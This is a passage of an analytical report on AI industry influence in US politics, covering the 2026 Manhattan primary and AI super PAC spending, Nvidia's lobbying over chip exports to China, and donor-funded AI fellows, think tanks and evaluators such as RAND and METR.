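New York's 12th congressional district covers much of central and upper Manhattan and is so Democratic that the party's primary normally decides who represents it. Bores entered the race in October 2025. His main opponent was Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly. Lasher had been Hochul's policy director, and both she and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, supported him.

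Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, made Bores its first target. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead, and it eventually accepted the weakened RAISE Act, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

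The largest group on the other side was Public First, which former Democratic congressman Brad Carson runs to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic gave it $20 million. Carson objected to the idea that his group was simply Anthropic's tool, and said he had already raised $30 million from non-profit organisations. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* gives each group's spending.

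| Super PAC | Who funds it | Position on Bores | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Think Big** (part of Leading the Future) | Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman, Perplexity, Lonsdale and others | Against | Over $8 million |
| **Jobs and Democracy PAC** (part of Public First) | Non-profits and, indirectly, Anthropic | For | Over $13 million |
| **You Can Push Back** | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic | For | $3.3 million |
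| **DREAM NYC** | AI workers and people with links to AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money | For | $2.5 million |

The widely repeated figure of $27 million comes from these sums. Later reports usually take it from Rogelberg's article in Fortune, which gives $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. Transformer had published the same totals. It compiles its figures from reports to the Federal Election Commission, where super PACs must declare their spending on a candidate within a day or two. The filings that are easiest to check fit the totals. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows $1.2 million against Bores by mid-February, and a later filing shows $6.5 million by 9 June. On the same day, Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) showed a total of only $3.9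 million, so about $9 million of that group's spending came in the last two weeks.

The total is sound, but Fortune's description of a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI is too simple. OpenAI itself did not donate, though its president did. Larsen and DREAM NYC together provided almost a third of the money supporting Bores. Transformer has also reported that Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections. That restriction may make little difference, since a donation that covers a group's other costs frees money for advertisements.

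Think Big's first advertisement, in December 2025, attacked the RAISE Act, saying that the bill "hands AI to state regulators" and that New York would lose jobs because of it. Later ones attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that sells to the immigration authorities, and for taking donations from its employees. Think Big chose this attack even though Palantir's co-founder helps to fund the group, which suggests that it doubted whether Democrats in Manhattan would punish a candidate for regulating AI. The advertisements also called Bores beholden to the rival super PACs, and his opponents in the race repeated the charge.

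Lasher won on 23 June, leading Bores by 39 percent to 35 when 87 percent of the vote had been counted. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

### What the money achieved

Neither side can easily claim that its money decided the result, since the side that lost spent more than twice as much as the other. Lasher had been the favourite from the start, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind him, more than Leading the Future spent on attacking Bores. The attacks may have helped Bores by making him famous. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10 percent chance of winning in November, when Leading the Future entered the race, and 31 percent the day before the vote.

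In March the two sides published conflicting polls. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reports that Public First's poll had Bores in first place with 20 percent, while Leading the Future's had him at 11 percent, 12 points behind the leader. Each group had an interest in publishing its result. Independent polls were more useful, and put Bores nine points behind in April and within four in May. He narrowed the gap before most of his allies' money arrived, so it is hard to credit the money for his gains.

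The effect on policy was smaller still. Lasher had supported the RAISE Act, and Carson said before the vote, "We win either way." Leading the Future failed if it wanted to keep supporters of AI regulation out of that seat.

Leading the Future probably cared more about influencing other politicians than about Bores. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that super PACs on both sides want to send legislators a signal. One side warns that regulating AI without the industry will cost them, and the other promises to protect them if they do it. Transformer compares the campaign to that of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million in 2024 against Ohio senator Sherrod Brown, who lost. Such a threat can work unnoticed, because a legislator who quietly drops a bill leaves no evidence. But Bores's defeat demonstrated the threat poorly, since he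 lost by only four points and attracted $19 million from people who disliked seeing him attacked.

Nationally, spending by the two sides was fairly even by late June. AI super PACs had spent more than $50 million in 35 elections, with nearly $28 million from groups that want stronger safety rules and $22 million from groups like Leading the Future. These groups mostly back incumbents, who usually win, so a high success rate would be weak evidence of their influence. Leading the Future also supports Democrats, and endorsed five of the party's House members in one week in April, as Chalfant noted. Meta has put $65 million into its own super PACs, which concentrate on state politics in California.

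### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia also spent a combined $7.5 million or so on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October 2026 analysis by the news division of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. That was 23 percent more than in the previous quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026.

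The $7.5 million total combines companies that want different things. Nvidia has lobbied mainly to sell more chips abroad, while OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for some federal rules. The total also leaves out Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which have larger lobbying budgets but spend them on many other subjects as well as AI. So it doesn't measure the industry's whole effort to influence AI policy, or its opposition to regulation. The Manhattan primary alone disproves the claim that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, made to POGO.

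American lobbying reports contain more than the British lists of ministers' meetings, but they omit the details that matter most for judging capture. Every quarter a company must declare roughly how much it spent, the subjects and bills it lobbied on, and which chambers or agencies it contacted. It doesn't have to name the officials it met, say whether it supported or opposed a bill, or disclose the wording it proposed. Staff who spend less than a fifth of their time on lobbying don't have to register. Advertising campaigns and grants to think tanks generally don't count as lobbying, and company spending in Albany or Sacramento appears in separate state records, if at all.

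A super PAC must name its donors in election filings, but if a donor is a non-profit, the public usually can't see who funded it. The public knows about Anthropic's $20 million donation to a non-profit because the company and Carson have talked about it. Another company could give the same amount to a similar group without disclosing it.

Better disclosure would still not show whether the spending worked. Companies tend to spend more when they expect to lose something, and in the third quarter of 2026 the AI industry faced a run of security incidents and growing support for regulation in both parties, so the increase in spending could be a sign of weakness. In New York, spending more did not bring better results. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million on a race whose winner supported the law it had attacked. The American Innovators Network spent a little over $300,000 against AI regulation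 in the state in 2025, according to Lapowsky, and by the end of that year Hochul had rewritten the bill. Company lobbyists and fundraisers were also working on her, so the network's spending doesn't explain the whole result, but one governor with a veto and a deadline was much easier to influence than the voters of Manhattan.

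## Nvidia and the export of AI chips to China

The president can decide on sales of AI chips to China almost alone, much as Governor Hochul could rewrite the RAISE Act, because Congress has left most export decisions to the executive branch. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, has benefited from this. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Donald Trump in person, and in 2025 Trump twice relaxed the limits on what Nvidia could sell in China.

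Governments can control chips more easily than most other things that go into a frontier model. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, but training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Officials can count chips and stop them at a border. The law is also much stronger on chips than on model testing, which remains voluntary.

### How a chip control works

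The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, gives each chip a score called total processing performance (TPP). The score is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips can each do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so they score roughly 15,800, which is above the main threshold of 4,800.

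A company needs a licence to sell a chip above the threshold to a Chinese customer. Since late 2023 this has applied to any customer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chip is going, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The control also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. Officials were to refuse licences for China by default. BIS can also add a company to its Entity List if it thinks the company threatens American security.

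BIS then has to find out where the chips end up. Its agents ask for sales records, inspect data centers and work with prosecutors, who had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump by November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, called his enforcement unit overburdened at a House hearing in July and asked for another $215 million, the congressional news service Legis1 reported. Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

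### From the first rules to the diffusion rule

The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, covering chips that had both high processing power and very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then legally sold China chips that kept most of the processing power but had slower connections. A year later, BIS dropped the test of connection speed and added a limit on performance per unit of chip area, to stop Chinese buyers from getting around the rule by using more, smaller chips. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) adds that the revision extended licensing to 43 countries because BIS feared that middlemen would pass chips on. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a performance score of about 2,400.

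In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his officials published the "diffusion rule", which would have controlled chip sales worldwide. Eighteen allies could buy freely, and China remained under the presumption of denial. Most other countries would each get a default allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s (Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025)). Companies had until 15 May to comply, but that month Trump's officials said they would not enforce the rule. Nvidia had opposed it, and Huang praised the decision.

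The Trump administration went 18 months without replacing the diffusion rule, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out. This is weak evidence that Nvidia got its way through access, because the rule was complicated and annoyed friendly governments, and Trump was cancelling much of Biden's AI policy anyway.

### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration acted against Nvidia's interests by requiring a licence for the H20, soon after Huang had attended a dinner at the president's Florida club. Nvidia expected the restriction to cost it $5.5 billion in the first quarter. On 14 July, days after Huang met Trump again, the company announced that the government had promised it licences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then called the H20 restriction a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales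 to China*). Huang met Trump on a Wednesday in August, and by that Friday the Commerce Department had begun to issue the licences (The Daily Star, *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China*).

The H200 was a much larger concession, since it scores more than six times as high as the H20. Huang met Trump and Republican senators in Washington in early December 2025. He told reporters that Nvidia wanted to balance national security with the ability to compete around the world, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Within a week, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to "approved customers in China" and that the United States would take 25 percent.

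Nvidia also won in Congress that month. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had wanted the annual defence bill to include his Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips. Nvidia led lobbying against it, with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the bill (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

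BIS published the conditions for H200 licences in January 2026. Sellers had to show that exports would not reduce supply for American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory had tested the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). While officials were writing these terms, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly told more than a dozen of them that he and Huang had met Trump, and said of the president, "He wants this to go fast" (Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), a republished news report). If the account is accurate, a company's lawyer was passing on the president's wishes to the officials deciding what the company could sell.

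### What Commerce approved

Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and by 11 May Commerce's BIS had approved 879,868 of them under these rules, about a quarter, according to licensing records that Brian Mast's House committee released on 19 November 2026. These were H200s and AMD's comparable MI325X. Even if every one were an H200, their combined TPP would be more than 17 times what the diffusion rule would have allowed a country such as India by default.

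None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May. Kessler confirmed in July that H200 shipments had begun, but Nvidia told investors in August that the Chinese government was restricting purchases. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China. The approvals are therefore a much better measure of what Washington was willing to allow than of how much computing power China gained.

Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, but RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) notes that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were added only in June, after the approvals. Tencent had been listed since January 2025, which makes its approval harder to defend than the others.

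Nvidia and AMD described the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, according to Mast's committee. Some of Nvidia's applications named two installers, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast calls fake companies. New York Times reporters found their listed offices empty. This is one of the warning signs BIS told exporters to look for in May 2025, though it doesn't prove smuggling. Nvidia replied that the approvals followed a review of more than half a year and came with strict conditions and limited volumes (Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*).

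Democrats demanded the H200 licensing information on 22 December 2025, two weeks after Trump's announcement, under a law that requires Commerce to give it to the responsible committees (Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks (2025)). The public waited another eleven months for it. Commerce had also been slow under earlier presidents. The House Foreign Affairs Committee complained in *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (2023) that BIS had answered a November 2020 request with only one small batch of documents, more than six months later.

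### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that builds data centers across Southeast Asia, imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment into Malaysia. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 because it suspected some of the chips were going to China. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June its agents inspected a Megaspeed site with the Singaporean authorities. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, reported in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

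In August Teter emailed the investigators to ask for a meeting, saying that Kessler, their superior, had given him permission to contact them. The agents refused, and some feared that contact would taint a case in which Nvidia itself might become a subject. Kessler told them to follow the rules. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*, which summarises the New York Times report, says there is no evidence that he ordered them to share information or change their findings. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case.

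Commerce says it followed the regulations, and Nvidia says it contacted officials to provide information and seek guidance. Both explanations are possible. A criminal inquiry is usually more serious than an administrative one, so the transfer would have been an unusual way to help Megaspeed. But it may have delayed the simplest remedy, which was to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Other agencies had proposed this, and Commerce did not act (IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*). It listed the company on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. In the meantime, a Malaysian subsidiary reportedly received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after June 2025. Nvidia says Commerce had permitted the sales, and Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers.

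The listing came only after a scandal. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues report that Huang acknowledged an affair with her and resigned on 12 November. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not decided whether she was a spy. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Huang said he never gave her confidential information.

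For judging policy, how Huang got his job back matters more than the affair. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its directors. Huang testified that Trump called him twice during his 11 days away. Trump is unlikely to treat an executive he helped in this way as just another applicant for a licence.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without buying them, by renting computing power from data centers in countries such as Malaysia. The 2023 rule stopped them from importing the chips through foreign subsidiaries, but it did not expressly mention renting. Exports to Southeast Asia rose quickly.

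BIS announced an interim rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data center anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. That is the computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centers that already sell such companies more than this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that meets the reporting requirements.

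BIS adds together the computing power of data centers that work as a unit, but apparently doesn't do so for unconnected ones. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 chips at each of several separate sites. This would help it run a finished model for many customers, but would be much less useful for training a large new one, because training needs chips that exchange data constantly.

The rule may be vulnerable in court. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over such rentals. Congress has not passed the bill (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS now argues that the 2023 rule already covered rentals, which would mean the government left a ban unenforced for three years. A court that rejects this argument could annul part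 of the new rule.

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which is unusual for an agency with its own specialists. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of a split within the government. The New York Times alleged that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had tried to weaken the chip restrictions, and that a company planning to supply a Chinese technology giant from Malaysia was a client of the financial firm his sons now lead (Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*). House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced him, but as of early December nobody had shown that they did.

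### The case for selling

Huang argues that a ban gives Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, a protected market in which to improve. If Chinese developers build on Nvidia's chips instead, they will depend on American technology that Washington can restrict later. Some of Trump's officials agree. They also argued in January that the chips China would get were generations behind the latest ones, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). They exaggerated the gap, because the H200 is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the best it was selling at the time.

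The dependence argument is worth taking seriously, even if the motive behind it is purely commercial. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* presents both this argument and the opposing view that sales fill gaps in China's own supply. It adds that Beijing already seeks self-reliance and restricts foreign companies as Chinese ones catch up. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China would develop its own chips whatever Washington did, and that American chips would simply give it "a big boost" during the years it took to do so. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so he has a commercial interest too.

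Beijing's behaviour supports Amodei's view more than Huang's. China's government is limiting its companies' purchases of H200s to avoid becoming dependent on Nvidia, and it can let them buy just enough to cover a shortage. Huang is probably right that the controls encouraged Huawei, but China's leaders wanted a domestic chip industry before October 2022 and would hardly give up that goal because Nvidia could sell there again.

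Trade bargaining explains the H20 decision better than favouritism towards Nvidia does. China controls most of the world's supply of refined rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and in the summer of 2025 Washington was lifting several export controls in return for them. Trump's negotiators had insisted that the H20 was not part of the talks, so Bessent's later admission that it was might have been an excuse for a favour to Nvidia. But Washington also lifted controls on chip-design software, which Nvidia doesn't sell, and it would have had no reason to do that if it were only helping Nvidia.

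### Does the evidence prove capture?

Carpenter and Moss ask first for a statement of the public interest. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 supplies one that both sides can use. It directs the government to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm American security, which makes 150,000 advanced chips for a company on the Pentagon's list hard to justify. But the Act also says that American technological leadership requires companies to be competitive in world markets, so Huang has an argument too.

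Policy shifted in Nvidia's favour between April and December 2025, as the company wanted. Nvidia asked for specific decisions, and its chief executive took the requests to the official who could grant them. Three times in six months, a decision came within days of a meeting between the two. No other American or British case of frontier AI policy has such a direct link between a company and the official who decided. The timing is less conclusive than it looks, because executives also ask for meetings when they know a decision is near.

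Nvidia also failed to get much of what it wanted. Commerce had approved only a quarter of the chips the sellers requested, Trump refused to allow Blackwell sales, and in November 2026 his administration restricted the overseas data centers that had become important customers. Corrosive capture is therefore quite likely for the H200 decision, which trade explains less well, and only plausible for the H20 decision. It is unproven for both because Trump may have believed the argument about dependence. Huang was the most persistent advocate of that argument, so even a full record of Trump's thinking might not distinguish his own belief from the effect of Nvidia's lobbying.

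The evidence on Megaspeed is weaker. It shows that Nvidia had unusual access to the investigators' superior and that Commerce was slow, but not that the two were connected.

### A fast president and a slow Congress

The executive branch changed its chip policy quickly when it wanted to. It restricted the H20 and reversed itself in three months, turned Trump's post about the H200 into a rule in about five weeks, and issued the rental rule 18 days after the first report about Megaspeed's former executive. But lawyers and officials had known about the rental gap for years, so the administration could evidently have acted much sooner. It seems to have acted out of embarrassment, after failing to act on the warnings.

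Congress took longer even when most members agreed. On 19 December 2025, Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review and block chip licences. His committee approved it on 21 January by 42 votes to 2, after adding a two-year ban on Blackwell sales (Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026)). David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, opposed it (Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026)). The bill had not become law 350 days after Mast introduced it.

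On 3 December 2026, shortly before Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, its chair, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to add this bill and two others to the annual defence bill. Eastland describes their contents, citing people familiar with the negotiations.

| Bill | What it would do | How much it would change |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Overwatch Act** | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; restrict remote access to advanced chips | Makes Trump's existing refusal to sell Blackwells binding; the ban does not reach the older H200 |
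| **Chip Security Act** | Make Commerce require location tracking or stock monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Nvidia had just announced tracking for some overseas customers, after an industry group it belongs to had doubted that tracking was feasible |
| **Match Act** | Restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, first by negotiating with allies and then by extending American controls abroad | Companies such as the Dutch firm ASML could still service restricted machines with American permission, which an earlier version would have banned |

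None of the three had become law by 4 December. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so their chances were good. Their progress suggests that Nvidia's influence in Congress had shrunk a great deal since it helped defeat the Gain AI Act a year earlier. When Banks reminded Huang at the hearing that he had called that bill "detrimental" to the United States, Huang said he did not remember the remark.

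The Overwatch Act's remote-access provisions could give the November rule a firmer legal basis. Until Congress passes them, a later Commerce secretary could withdraw the rule almost as quickly as the government issued it, because export controls are exempt from the usual notice-and-comment process.

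## Donor-funded fellows, think tanks and evaluators

Private donors pay for some of the American government's technical help on AI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, places technology experts in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks and pays their salaries. One had worked as an adviser in the office of Senator Jim Banks, whose Gain AI Act Nvidia helped to defeat in 2025. Horizon began with money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The grant-maker has close ties to effective altruism and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic, so critics suspect that his charity also serves that company's interests.

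### How a Horizon fellowship works

Horizon chooses the fellows, trains them part-time for about ten weeks and introduces them to possible hosts. Fellows decide where to apply, and each office decides whether to take them. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice for the 2027 intake, lists pay of $130,000 a year for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks. The host directs all the work, so Horizon has no formal say over it. But Horizon decides who is available, and an office that can't afford an AI specialist will find it hard to refuse a free one.

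By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Others went to the Pentagon, the Commerce Department, the White House and the conservative Heritage Foundation. One fellow worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied the controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both received offers to stay in government. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether its fellow had worked on the Gain AI Act.

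It is hard to tell how much of Horizon's money still comes from Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy provided about $2.9 million to start the programme, and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, gave $11.8 million in 2023. In Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a list compiled from tax filings, the two largest grants for 2024 total $10.9 million. They came through National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which manage accounts for donors whose names don't appear in the filings. Horizon's supporters also include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). The fund apparently belongs to the family of Joe Lonsdale, who later helped pay for Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores.

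Ethics rules differ across the government. Under House guidance, fellows may take outside pay if the fellowship mainly educates them, and offices should not assign them work that would benefit the sponsor. Senate offices must report externally paid fellows to the chamber's ethics committee, and the fellows must follow the Senate's code of conduct. Executive agencies can borrow people from universities and non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Anyone borrowed is subject to the criminal law that bars officials from handling matters that affect their own finances or their employer's. These rules deal mainly with the fellow and the sponsor, and much less with the sponsor's funders, who are the ones the critics worry about.

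### What Politico found in 2023

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks. Three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, write AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI, and his office would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan.

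Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called this a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. He said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. Open Philanthropy had described the fellowship somewhat differently in August 2022, writing that it would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also welcomed ideological diversity. That wording later disappeared from the programme's website.

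Politico showed that the fellows had an opportunity to influence bills, but not that any of them had changed one. Licensing had other supporters. OpenAI's Sam Altman had publicly asked Congress for it, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had joined Blumenthal's plan, which never became law.

The article's critics were more convincing about agenda-setting. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to catastrophes would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, added that Congress has so little attention for AI that it might act on it only once. Later events partly support them. The frontier laws in California and New York are about catastrophes, while Colorado replaced its AI discrimination law before the law took effect. But states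 have also passed many laws on the harms Raji described, and Colorado replaced its law more because of business opposition than because of fears of extinction.

Fellowships were only part of the spending. Open Philanthropy gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), almost all of the think tank's funding. It also gave several grants to the Center for a New American Security. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) found that most of the well-funded AI policy groups that had recently appeared in the city had links to effective altruism. CSET says it chooses its own research and recommendations. That may well be true, but a donor can also shape research by picking sympathetic researchers, without telling them what to write.

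### RAND and Biden's executive order

RAND, a much older think tank that does a lot of research for the federal government, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend it. Matheny had founded CSET and worked in Biden's White House, and in September 2023 he joined the trust that chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

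In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, sent several people a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked them to keep the document and its attribution "off the public internet". RAND said he made the request because the plan was not final.

In its second investigation, in December, Politico called RAND's researchers "a driving force" behind the reporting duties in Biden's order, according to a summary reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2023). In a September 2024 letter, Ted Cruz cited Politico's finding that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which contained those duties (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He added that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate panel six weeks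 before Biden signed it.

RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions and later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. But in October 2023 Matheny had told his staff that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action expected the following week. Both statements could be true if his staff did the drafting.

RAND's influence is therefore well documented, but Cruz went too far in treating it as industry influence. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", when it mostly distributes one couple's fortune. He also described Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's trust, although Matheny had left it nine months earlier. The order also left out the licences Alstott had proposed, which would have helped Anthropic and OpenAI keep rivals out much more than a duty to report would. The secrecy is harder to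 defend, because although a congressional aide who read Alstott's plan could judge its arguments, the public could not see that a think tank with a large new grant for AI research was circulating it.

### Sacks's charge against Anthropic and METR

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts that by August 2026 he was comparing the company's proposals for federal testing to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and named the non-profit METR as a possible evaluator. Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

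Erick Erickson makes the full argument in a Townhall column. He says that Anthropic's investors fund groups that warn about AI, that those groups then supply the experts and evaluators for a new regulator, and that the regulator imposes audits that Anthropic can afford and start-ups can't. He adds that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote nearly all of the column. The column contains at least one error, which is that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led that round, and Moskovitz took part in it.

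Moskovitz is linked to Anthropic through shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites Forbes reports that he and Tuna moved their shares into a non-profit in early 2025, and that the holding could be as much as 0.8 percent of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a stake of that size would be worth more than $7 billion. Moskovitz says there is "no personal benefit", and Coefficient Giving's chief executive says the shares did not go to Coefficient itself. But a charity that owns the shares can give away much more if Anthropic prospers.

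The two organisations also have personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Another Open Philanthropy official, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

The link from Moskovitz to METR is much weaker. METR's published list of supporters includes The Audacious Project, a fund-raising initiative run by the conference organisation TED, but not Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. The list ends with "many others", so it doesn't rule them out. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), that initiative raised about $38 million for a joint project with RAND, and METR's share was about $17 million. Tallinn is a better example for Sacks. METR's list names the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs much of Tallinn's giving, so money from an Anthropic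 investor probably helps pay for METR's work.

METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. But METR now refuses all donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies, according to its *Why donate?*.

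The accusation about staff is the best supported, because METR has admitted most of it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre alongside some of them. He argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Kwak thought relationships like these made bank regulators too sympathetic to banks. But they could soften METR's judgment of OpenAI as easily as of Anthropic, and nobody has identified a finding that METR changed for either company.

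Sacks and Erickson overlooked a more direct conflict of interest. METR also lists Britain's AISI among its funders, and AISI wants METR to review AISI's July 2026 testing incident.

Such problems are hard for other evaluators to avoid too. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be "fairly compensated", as in more established industries. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, has contracts with large AI companies such as Google, built a mathematics test with OpenAI and takes grants from Coefficient Giving. An evaluator that refuses company money needs donors, and the donors most willing to fund tests for dangerous AI are people who already believe the danger is real.

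### Donors' beliefs and companies' interests

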